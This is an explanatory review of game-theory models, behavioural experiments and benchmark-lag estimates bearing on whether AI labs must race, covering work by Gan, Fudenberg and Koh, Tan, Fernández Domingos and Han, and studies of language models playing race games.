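| Three labs, prize unaffected by speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
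| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule in the last row is close to a pause. Labs would finish within six years only because Gan assumes their computing power doubles every six months. A rule that delayed arrival by no more than a year would still lower the risk from 75% to 47%.

If every lab immediately open-sourced its capability findings, none could get ahead, so the contest would end. Each lab's research would also advance everyone's models and raise the shared danger, so the lab would take all of that danger into account. The labs would then slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan calls this an ideal case. In practice, labs release findings late and keep some private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

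In Gan's model, higher safety spending lowers risk much less without a common rule on speed. When every lab must spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the labs raise capability research to 75%, and the risk falls only to about 54%. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, the risk would be about 4%. Gan therefore expects that the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary pledge on safety controls and audits, will not slow the race.

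### What one lab's restraint achieves

Gan's results do not support the claim that one lab slowing down alone makes the world no safer, but they do show that one lab cannot achieve much of what a common rule would. The next table shows what happens when one of the three labs commits to a lower research share and the other two respond. Before that commitment, the risk was 75%.

| Research share of the restrained lab | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab restrains itself | Risk if all three do | Part of the full reduction that one lab achieves |
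|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

The rivals slow a little because each now expects a larger share of the prize, so another month's lead adds proportionally less. But with three labs, rivals would instead respond to a small act of restraint by speeding up if the prize were worth less than three times a lab's guaranteed stake, and in Gan's baseline it is worth exactly three times that stake.

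By Gan's formulas, if one lab cuts its research share from 50% to 10%, it arrives almost ten months after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to about 19%. Its expected payoff hardly changes, however, because it is more likely that anyone survives to collect the prize. If the lab cuts its share to 0.06%, its chance of winning falls to about 1% and its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, while each rival's payoff more than doubles.

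The second premise of the necessity claim is that slowing down forfeits the advantage. In this model, a lab that slows moderately does forfeit much of its chance at the prize, but the lower risk makes up for almost all of that loss. This result depends on the very high starting risk. A lab that estimated the danger at a few per cent would gain much less from reducing it.

Gan has also modelled restraint between countries. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a follower starts six months behind the leader, and knowledge spreading from the leader closes about a tenth of the gap each month. If the leader pauses alone at the best moment and continues its safety research, the global probability of catastrophe is 29% when a full-speed takeoff would last 18 months and 49% when it would last 36.

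### How much depends on assumed numbers

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs to Gan's model. Both are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group also estimated that a strict safety regime would cut the risk to 40%, and Gan uses this figure to set how quickly safety research reduces danger. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then chooses the value of *κ* that makes this their best choice. The model therefore cannot confirm that competition makes labs go this fast, but it does show how strong the contest would have to be for them to do so.

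Nobody has measured *κ*, and the results are sensitive to it. If it were half as large, three racing labs would use 8% of their computing power for capability research, take 29 months and face a 49% risk. If it were twice as large, they would go as fast as the model allows.

Gan reports that removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, but this share depends on what is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, and then removing the hazard externality lowers it to 6%. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the risk from 75% to 33%, and the contest then accounts for 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight to every private gain from speed. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the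 gap.

When Gan lowers the starting risk from 75% to 25%, the contest's average contribution falls to 44%, and the hazard externality becomes the larger cause. Below a starting risk of about 12%, no value of *κ* fits the assumed research share, because impatience and the hazard externality alone would push labs above that share. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, which should be lower than the model's figure because they do not assume a full-speed takeoff. Still, if the true risk were in that range, ending the contest for the prize would not be enough to slow the labs down.

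The model's most important assumption is that safety researchers learn from extra time. If they didn't, delay would only prolong everyone's exposure to dangerous systems, and neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would choose to delay.

### When firms can slow down without a rule

In Gan's model, each lab chooses its research share once and keeps to it. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any moment and respond to each other. Their speeds can range from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the maximum). A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold, and the danger may increase the further above it that firm is. Pacing means that both firms advance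 together at the threshold's speed, *g*.

A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate *β*. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of a race as a single rate, *λ*, the constant hazard that would make racing as unattractive as the actual one does. They then look for equilibria in which firms respond only to the current positions:

- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not.
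- If *λ* is between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a year of full-speed development adds 10% to a firm's profits and takes 5% from its rival's, and that safety advances at half of full speed. If both firms slow to the speed of safety progress, each gives up 2.5% of profit growth a year. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up 5%, because its rival's progress still reduces its profits. Racing is therefore the only stable outcome if the risk of disaster is below 2.5% a year. Above 5%, a firm would slow down for a while even against a rival that never did. Between 2.5% and 5%, the firms are in an assurance game, in which each slows down only if it expects the other to. If profits responded more strongly to progress,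 both limits would rise in proportion, so firms in a very lucrative market might rationally race at much higher risk.

In that middle range, a firm cannot bring about the better outcome just by slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which a firm with a small lead paces until its rival catches up, then resumes racing because the rival is still racing. The firm gives up its lead for a short period of safety and ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. With the same profits and danger but a rival ready to reciprocate, its slowdown would have led to permanent pacing.

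Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain. But if the danger rises steadily with distance above the threshold, racing can still be an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability.

Hidden capabilities make pacing harder. Labs usually have internal models that the public has not seen, so Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay. If safety advances half as fast as a firm racing at full speed and the delay is six months, a firm can secretly race for those six months and gain a three-month lead before its rival can respond. The rival can then race too, but it cannot catch up if both are at full speed. Pacing fails at any delay when the danger is low, survives only with a short enough delay when the danger is moderate, and can survive any delay when the danger is high enough.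 Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, outside assessors with roughly an employee's access to a lab, could shorten the delay by reporting on internal models.

Trust between firms matters as well as observation. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms whose decision to stop is irreversible. If the firms see each other's decisions immediately and know each other to be rational, they stop at a definite point, but never earlier than a monopolist would, and even a monopolist accepts some danger for the sake of profit. If they learn of a rival's decision too slowly, they may race until disaster strikes. They do so in every equilibrium if each thinks it too likely that the other is a "crazy type" that will never stop. At intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring can at first do harm, because each firm is tempted to wait until it has seen the other stop.

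Fudenberg and Koh choose their numbers for illustration and do not estimate *α*, *β*, *g* or *λ* for real labs. They prove that competition alone does not make racing inevitable, but they do not show which of the three conditions holds today.

### When the size of the catastrophe stops mattering

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much darker conclusion. Two countries or firms are close to AGI, and each must decide whether to deploy it first. Let *q* be the probability that the system is safe, *V* its value, *D* the loss that each side suffers in a catastrophe and *I* the cost of deployment. If the winner takes everything, the side that deploys first can expect

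*qV* − (1 − *q*)*D* − *I*,

while the side that comes second can expect −(1 − *q*)*D*. Both expressions include the catastrophe, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Coming first is better whenever *qV* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

For example, suppose *q* = 0.5, *V* = 6, *D* = 10 and *I* = 1. Coming first has an expected value of −3 and coming second −5, so a player rushes to deploy a system even though it expects a loss. Doubling *D* lowers the values to −8 and −10, and the player still rushes. Tan calls the range of values in which this happens the "suicide region", and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a country that does not attack can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason it has to wait.

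Players who consider themselves more careful than their rivals have a further reason to hurry. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and calculates it as *D* multiplied by the difference between the two sides' chances of building a safe system. It formalizes the argument that someone else would build AI less safely. It also implies that those who most fear a catastrophe may be the keenest to deploy first, if they trust themselves more than they trust others.

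Tan's comparison leaves out the case in which neither side deploys. In the example, both sides then get 0, which is better than −3. Including that case makes this an assurance game again, in which mutual restraint can be stable. Tan rules out mutual restraint by assuming that the race is already under way and that the opponent's acceleration is "the default". The model therefore assumes the third premise of the necessity claim, that rivals will not slow down, and cannot be evidence for it. Tan acknowledges that a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose before the race begins, allows stable cooperation once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first.

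The model is more useful for finding remedies. One is a large deposit that a player would forfeit for deploying an uncertified system. Only that player would bear the cost, so it would not cancel out. Tan calculates that the deposit would have to be 2*D* to make the player as cautious as someone who cared about both sides, and concedes that nobody could post that much. Another remedy is to split the prize equally, which would remove the reason to be first.

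### Why the models disagree

The models differ over whether fear of a catastrophe restrains anyone. In Tan's model it does not, because Tan assumes that somebody will deploy an equally risky system in any case, so one competitor's restraint doesn't change the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a higher hazard makes pacing easier to sustain, because they assume that a leader who stops lowers the danger at least until its rival catches up, and that the rival may then stop as well.

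The papers also seem to reach different conclusions about whether it helps for competitors to know more about each other. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are more likely to cause a disaster when they know more about everyone's capabilities. In the two-team example with *µ* and *e* equal to 1, the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when capabilities become public, because a leader with a close competitor cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Fudenberg and Koh generally find that openness helps. But the teams in the older model choose once and cannot react to what they learn, whereas firms that observe each other over time can reward restraint and respond to a breach. Tan expects monitoring to calm the early part of a race but set off a sprint at the end, when a player sees that its rival is about to win.

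Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic than Gan about the effect of a single firm's restraint. They find that if one firm convincingly commits to a slower, safer approach, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all the firms better off. The two results may be compatible. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that coming first is enormously valuable, and Gan also finds that rivals slow down in response to restraint when the prize is large compared with what every lab receives anyway.

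There is more agreement that additional competitors increase the danger, although Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In Gan's model, if each additional lab brings its own full share of hazard, individual labs may slow down as the industry grows, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

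When these economists call racing rational, they mean it serves the competitor's own interests. Gan's common rule maximises the labs' joint payoff and leaves out the gains to consumers and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. Tan's benchmark for society sums only the two players' losses. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster matters to a firm only because it ends the firm's profits, and they note that firms would find it easier to slow down if they also counted the losses to society.

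## What experiments with race games found

Mathematical models of a race assume that each competitor works out its best response to the others. To test whether people do this, researchers can have them race for real money. Earlier contest experiments showed that people often take greater risks when most of the reward goes to the winner, but hardly any involved a repeated race in which danger accumulated as competitors went faster.

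### A race between paired strangers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) set up such a race on Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. Between June 2024 and July 2025 they recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Their main analysis covers 338.

Each participant ran an imaginary company competing with one other participant for "technological supremacy". The instructions never mentioned AI. In each round, both players chose simultaneously between Safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choice, progress, earnings and accumulated risk. A race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one.

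Players earned points worth 2p each. If both chose Safe, each got 1 point for the round, and if both chose Unsafe, each got 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The company that had advanced furthest at the end won another 100 points, and tied companies got 50 each. The loser faced no risk of a setback, but a winner, or either company in a tie, could suffer one that wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner that had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

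From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. They were not safer at 90% than at 60%, contrary to the researchers' publicly registered prediction. The researchers had also expected people's general appetite for risk to affect how they raced. They measured it by asking each participant to pick one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70, but the choice did not predict how people raced.

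Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing that people did not behave as their original model predicted. In a simple comparison, that group made significantly more Unsafe choices than the other two. However, this comparison treats the two members of a pair as independent, although each was reacting to the other. The groups also differed in nationality. In the 10% group, 69% were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. In a regression that accounts for both problems, the maximum risk has no significant effect.

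The opponent's last move was a better predictor. In the basic regression, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had chosen Unsafe, which would raise a 50% chance to 70%. The registered analysis, which accounts for some pairs being more inclined to play Unsafe than others, gave a smaller effect that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. People who opened with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later, though this link weakened when the regression included the opponent's moves and the state of the race.

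The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe rose by about a third for each step they were behind. That result is barely significant in one version of the regression and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, by contrast, the estimates suggest that those who were ahead were more likely to choose it again. This may be because choosing Unsafe puts a player ahead, so the leaders include many people who favoured Unsafe from the start.

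None of these patterns was among the registered predictions, and they are associations, not proven causes. They still make it plausible that people with no special taste for risk will take risks because a rival does. Players were also more likely to choose Safe after their opponent had done so, which fits the idea that restraint depends on what each side expects of the other.

A lab's board might not behave the same way. The participants were anonymous strangers who had two minutes for each decision and could earn a bonus of at most £5. A board has lawyers, investors to answer to, and months to decide, and it will meet the same rivals again for years. Those conditions could make it more or less careful than the participants.

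### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

Within a single round, Unsafe gives a player more points whatever the other player does, as racing does in a prisoner's dilemma. Unlike in that game, the players get more if both race (2 points each) than if both hold back (1 point each), a pattern game theorists call Deadlock. Only the possible setback at the end can give the players a reason to regret racing.

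To see when it does, suppose that each company makes the same choice throughout. A race lasts nine rounds on average, the first five plus an expected four more. (The instructions told participants ten, an arithmetic slip that the researchers noticed only afterwards.) If *r* is the maximum risk, the expected totals are:

- **Both Safe:** 9 × 1 + 50 = 59 points each, with no risk.
- **Both Unsafe:** (1 − *r*) × (9 × 2 + 50) = (1 − *r*) × 68 points each.
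- **One of each:** (1 − *r*) × (9 × 2.4 + 100) = (1 − *r*) × 121.6 for the Unsafe company, and 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 for the Safe one.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, the whole race is still a deadlock, but barely. At 60% and 90% it is an assurance game, in which the best reply is to match the rival. The race would be a prisoner's dilemma only if the maximum risk were between about 13% and 51%, and none of the three groups played with a risk in that range.

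The two assurance games require very different amounts of trust. At 60%, a player should choose Safe only if it thinks there is at least a 68% chance that its rival will do the same. At 90%, a 3% chance is enough. Yet participants chose Unsafe equally often in both groups. They may have found the sums too hard or the stakes too small, or they may have paid more attention to their opponent than to the risk. Models that assume competitors respond accurately to danger would have predicted these players' behaviour badly.

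### Strategies that react to the rival

Participants could change course during a race, and many seem to have done so in response to their opponent. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore built a model with four strategies:

- **Always Safe** chooses Safe in every round.
- **Always Unsafe** chooses Unsafe in every round.
- **Conditionally Safe** opens with Safe, then copies the rival's previous move.
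- **Conditionally Antisocial Safe** opens with Unsafe, then copies the rival's previous move.

In the evolutionary model, simulated players tend to adopt strategies that earn more than their own, and occasionally switch at random. When they imitate success closely, Always Unsafe becomes the most common strategy at a maximum risk of 10%, Conditionally Antisocial Safe at 60% and Conditionally Safe at 90%.

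Always Safe never prevails, because a rival can beat it with a single Unsafe move. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, for example, a Conditionally Antisocial Safe player opens with Unsafe, then copies its opponent's Safe moves and wins by half a step. Its risk of a setback is a ninth of the maximum, or 10%, so its expected total is 0.9 × (2.4 + 8 + 100), or about 99 points, compared with 59 if both had always chosen Safe. A company known to hold back unconditionally therefore gives its rival an incentive to edge ahead.

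With close imitation, the model predicts Unsafe choices about 99%, 98% and 2% of the time at the three risk levels, which is very different from what the participants did. The researchers match the data much better by making imitation very weak and random switching more common. They also chose the strategies after seeing how people played, so the model offers a possible explanation of the results but does not independently confirm it.

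The success of Conditionally Safe at 90% also depends on an unrealistic feature of the game, which is that a player can avoid the danger by coming second. Against an Always Unsafe rival in a nine-round race, Conditionally Safe finishes half a step behind and keeps 16.6 points without any risk, while the winner can expect only about 11.8. Coming second would offer no protection if the winner's system could cause a catastrophe for everyone, as in the equilibrium models of Gan and others. The experiment cannot show how people would respond to such a shared danger.

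### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, a larger team that also included Fernández Domingos and Han put language models into the game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, several of them small, inexpensive versions, each playing against copies of itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rates for the models were 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, and 73% to 83% for Google's three Gemini models.

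Some of the models responded to risk much more than people did. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe in nearly every round when the maximum risk was 10% and in almost none when it was 90%, which is close to the strategy with the highest expected total. Gemini 3 Flash's rate of Unsafe choices fell from 100% at the lowest risk to 54% at the highest, while GPT-5-nano's stayed between 12% and 15% at every risk level.

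An average also doesn't show how varied the play is. Pham and colleagues grouped races by their first five rounds and found eleven patterns, all of which occurred among the human players. Claude Opus 5's races all fell into only two of them. GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as the human players, but about half of its races fitted none of the patterns.

The team also ran races with three, four and five companies, using the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time as the number of companies rose, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither became steadily less safe as rivals were added. But adding companies also changed the payoffs, so these results do not isolate the effect of having more rivals. In each round the companies divide 4 points in proportion to their speed, and every company that chooses Safe loses 1. If all of them choose Safe, each earns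 1 point with two companies, 0 with four and -0.2 with five.

These differences would matter if labs asked AI models for advice on strategy. Two labs consulting different models might get opposite recommendations, while several using the same model could lose the variety of judgement that human advisers bring. The wording of the question could matter even more. When the researchers described a company's executive as highly tolerant of risk rather than highly averse to it, the share of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. An executive whose request showed a preference for bold strategies might mistake the answer for independent advice.

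A sensible-looking choice also doesn't prove that a model has followed the game. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that was not one of the seven. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of those that required updating the state of the race and 17% of those that required calculating an expected payoff. Larger models may do far better, but a lab would need to check that before relying on one.

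*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) raises the possibility that companies might also use AI to help write the rules that govern them, and describes games in which language models played regulators, developers and users. Developers and regulators tended to behave worse when users trusted them only conditionally than when users trusted them fully. This counts against the idea that wary customers will discipline the industry, though the result comes from simulated users and not from a market.

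### Messages, agreements and talk of a race

Competitors might find it easier to hold back if they can talk to each other. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) tested this with four language models in a simpler game about war. In each round, two players chose whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The payoffs were ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma, but the players did not know how many rounds there would be. Without messages, 65% of games ended in an attack, compared with 42.5% when the players could send each other non-binding public messages.

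The whole drop came from fewer attacks in the first round, and players saw each other's messages only from the second round on, so the content of the messages can hardly explain it. The prospect of communicating seems to have led the models to attack less.

Other changes made peace less likely. With three players, 81% of games ended in an attack. When Chupilkin told two players that there would be exactly ten rounds, every game ended in one. An attack in the last round cannot provoke retaliation, so each side can expect one and has a reason to strike a round earlier. The same reasoning then applies to every earlier round. A belief that the AI race has a definite finish line might undermine cooperation in a similar way. However, the models differed greatly, and Anthropic's Sonnet never attacked in the two-player games of unknown length, with or without messages.

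Talk about a race could affect how willing people are to compete. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a survey experiment reported in 2019, gave Americans different short articles about an AI arms race with China. An article warning that the race could lead to a catastrophic war lowered support for more military spending on AI by 27%. One urging the United States to stay ahead had little effect, as did one that combined the warning about war with an appeal to common humanity. But everyone in the survey, including those who read no article, had first been told that leading analysts thought an arms race was beginning, so the experiment could not show how people would respond if nobody mentioned a race.

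The closest exercise to real decisions about AI is Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams act as the American and Chinese governments and as technology companies. They can negotiate, spy and keep research secret. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between 2020 and 2024, nearly all of which included people with some expertise in AI. The companies almost always raced when their research was public. In the few games where the teams agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, at least one team usually broke the agreement in secret. No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. The games that ended well nearly always involved coordination between competitors.

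These are the recollections of three facilitators who also helped design the game, and they had written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. They built it so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so the frequency of races is weak evidence about the real world. The refusals to delay are stronger evidence, because the players made that choice themselves. But sessions lasted less than five hours on average, and a team that deployed a dangerous system near the end had no later rounds in which to face the consequences.

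## How long a lead lasts and what slowing would cost

A team that refuses to delay assumes that delaying would make it lose its position. How much it would lose depends on how far behind its competitors are and how quickly they catch up. Analysts can estimate both from models' scores on standard tests, called benchmarks.

### How far behind the followers are

Most estimates of how long a lead lasts compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which people can use only through a company's service. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between a publicly available closed model first reaching a given score on the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, and a major open-weight model with the same score becoming available. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it became downloadable in November 2026.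 Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind in December. Among earlier models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, Kimi K3 95 and DeepSeek-R1 130. A lag keeps growing until the follower's next release, so Kimi K3.1 Pro's had reached 93 days by December 3.

Other analysts use different measures. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares how long a task models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* separates public benchmarks from private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Two further estimates cover hacking skills. One is from Britain's AI Security Institute (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026), and the other is from Epoch researchers (reported in Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief*, October 2026).

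| Comparison | Measure | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight behind closed | Epoch index, since January 2026 | 4 on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed | Length of tasks | 4.4 | Mozilla |
| Open-weight behind closed | Public benchmarks | 4–6 | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Open-weight behind closed | Private benchmarks | 8–10 | *How far behind are open models?* |
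| Open-weight behind closed | Hacking, July 2026 | 4–7 | AISI |
| Open-weight behind closed | Hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 | Mantell and Stewart |
| Chinese behind American | Epoch index, since 2023 | 7 on average (4–14) | Epoch AI |

The lag is much longer on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to tests they can see. Headline scores can also understate the lag. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes how Kimi K3 seemed to have caught up when it was released five weeks after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Kimi K3 was about three months behind by Raschka's method.

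The gap is not steadily closing either. In June 2026, Dborin extended a popular trend line in *Prediction*, and it showed open-weight models catching up completely on December 3. He was sceptical because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months. On December 3, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, describes a cycle in which a leader jumps ahead and others replicate what it did.

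All these figures leave out models that labs have built but not released. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a forum comment, gives an example of how much this can matter. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 and matched a model that Anthropic had released in February, a gap of under two months. But Anthropic already had its stronger Mythos model in February, so the commenter puts the gap at about six months when unreleased models are counted. That is a guess, and Chinese labs may have unreleased models too. The gap between released models is the right measure of what a lab's customers could buy elsewhere. For military power, or for AI that speeds up AI research, the gap that includes unreleased models matters more, but outsiders cannot measure it.

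### What first place is worth

The leading American labs are closer to one another. According to Mantell and Stewart, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied for first on Epoch's index on October 23, 2026, with 169 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. Epoch equates 8 points with about four months, so Google was roughly six weeks behind. Less than three weeks later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) reported a score of 174 for Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2.

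How often the leading lab changed in 2026 depends on the measure. In May, two American law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), wrote in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the labs were trading places on the leaderboards every month. On the Progress Index, however, Anthropic's models were the first to reach the levels Raschka looked up for June and September, and another Anthropic model led in December. Other labs may have led in between. A lab can evidently return to the top several times without getting far ahead.

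Arbel and Tokson argue that first place brings little lasting commercial advantage because AI products have few network effects, meaning they don't become much more useful as more people use them. Customers can switch to whichever model is cheaper or better. Epoch AI found that the best open models that can run on a home computer match the frontier within a year, and concluded that a lab would find it hard to keep a market advantage if its models stopped improving.

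A lead is still profitable while it lasts. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, observes that many people still pay for the most intelligent model, and that closed labs keep making more valuable tasks possible. User feedback may give closed labs a more durable advantage. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that they could train their models directly on this feedback, which would be hard for open-weight developers to match.

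Short leads therefore weaken the first premise of the necessity claim, that arriving first brings a large and lasting advantage. But they strengthen the second premise for a single lab, because if rivals can offer the same capability within months, a lab that stops improving will soon have nothing distinctive to sell.

### How followers catch up

Arbel and Tokson describe several ways know-how spreads. Google published the transformer, the basis of today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. Researchers also take knowledge with them when they join a competitor. Some labs give their models away. DeepSeek built versions of R1 on Meta's open Llama models, and Meta reportedly set up teams to work out DeepSeek's methods. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* reports that other Chinese labs start from DeepSeek's open models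 and close the remaining gap with further training.

A leader can also help its followers by showing that an approach works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. The company revealed little about its method, but competitors now knew that the approach worked and could concentrate on it. DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach, four months later.

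Distillation needs only access to the stronger model. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had drawn more than 16 million exchanges from its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that Chinese organisations were using increasingly sophisticated forms of distillation, partly to make up for their limited access to American chips.

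Falling costs also help followers. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate by Cottier and colleagues that the price of using a model with a given benchmark score may fall 10- to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Even at the 10-fold rate, the price would drop by almost half in three months. Estimates also vary by test. In other work the paper cites, the cost of solving a problem fell about 24-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and only 3-fold on another. These are mostly costs of running a model, so they show how soon customers can get a former frontier capability at a low price, but not how much a follower must spend to train its next model.

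Arbel and Tokson conclude from this that the image of a race is backwards, because a leader that accelerates often speeds up its competitors too. The spending figures are consistent with that. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet Zhipu, now called Z.ai, made the open-weight model that scored highest on Epoch's hacking index in October. Clever engineering may explain part of this, but labs with so little computing power would probably be much further behind if they had to discover everything themselves.

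Some technological leads last for decades. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories, capital and manufacturing skills that nobody can download. By the same reasoning, an American lead in chips should outlast a lead in models.

### Whether self-improvement would make a small lead decisive

The best argument against relying on this pattern is that recursive self-improvement could break it.

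Suppose a follower is three months behind the leader, and research becomes three times as fast once a lab reaches a certain level of capability. By the time the follower reaches that level, the leader has worked at the faster rate for three months and made nine months' worth of ordinary progress. The follower then speeds up too and needs three months to cover that distance. The lead is still three months, but the difference in capability has tripled.

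Arbel and Tokson emphasise that the lead in time stays the same, and argue that competitors will catch up soon after their own systems enter the cycle. They also expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to stop growth from becoming exponential. Someone who fears a decisive lead can answer that three months might be enough for the leader to do something irreversible, such as disabling a rival's defences. The disagreement is therefore about how much capability a lab can gain in a few months, and how quickly a government could use it.

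The leader's advantage would also grow if its research sped up more than the follower's. If the follower in the example could only double its speed because it had fewer chips, it would fall another month of ordinary progress further behind every month. But the leader's chips would cause that growing gap, and it would still have them if it had first slowed down for a while.

Amodei dates the effect of self-improvement to about the summer of 2026, but the public lags do not show followers falling further behind since then. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release, and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind. This is weak evidence, since a lab whose research had accelerated might not release its best models.

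### How much of the lead a slowdown would use up

Amodei's warning that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead can be put into numbers. Let *L* be the lead in months and *S* the slowdown, meaning the number of months by which the leader falls behind its old schedule. Working at half speed for a year, for example, is a slowdown of six months. If the follower keeps its own pace, the remaining lead is

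*L* − *S*.

Epoch puts the average Chinese lag at seven months. If the leader moved at half speed for a year while the follower kept its pace, the lead would shrink by six months, to one month. If the lead were three months to begin with, the follower would end up three months ahead.

This assumes that the follower would go just as fast if the leader slowed down. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, object that what matters is how large the gap would be after the United States slowed. They divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part, from China's own chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other routes. If the derived part is a share *d* of the follower's progress and shrinks in proportion to the leader's speed, a month lost by the leader also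 costs the follower *d* months. The remaining lead is then

*L* − (1 − *d*)*S*,

and the leader can slow by *L*/(1 − *d*) months before losing it. If *d* is one half, a seven-month lead allows a slowdown of 14 months and a three-month lead allows six.

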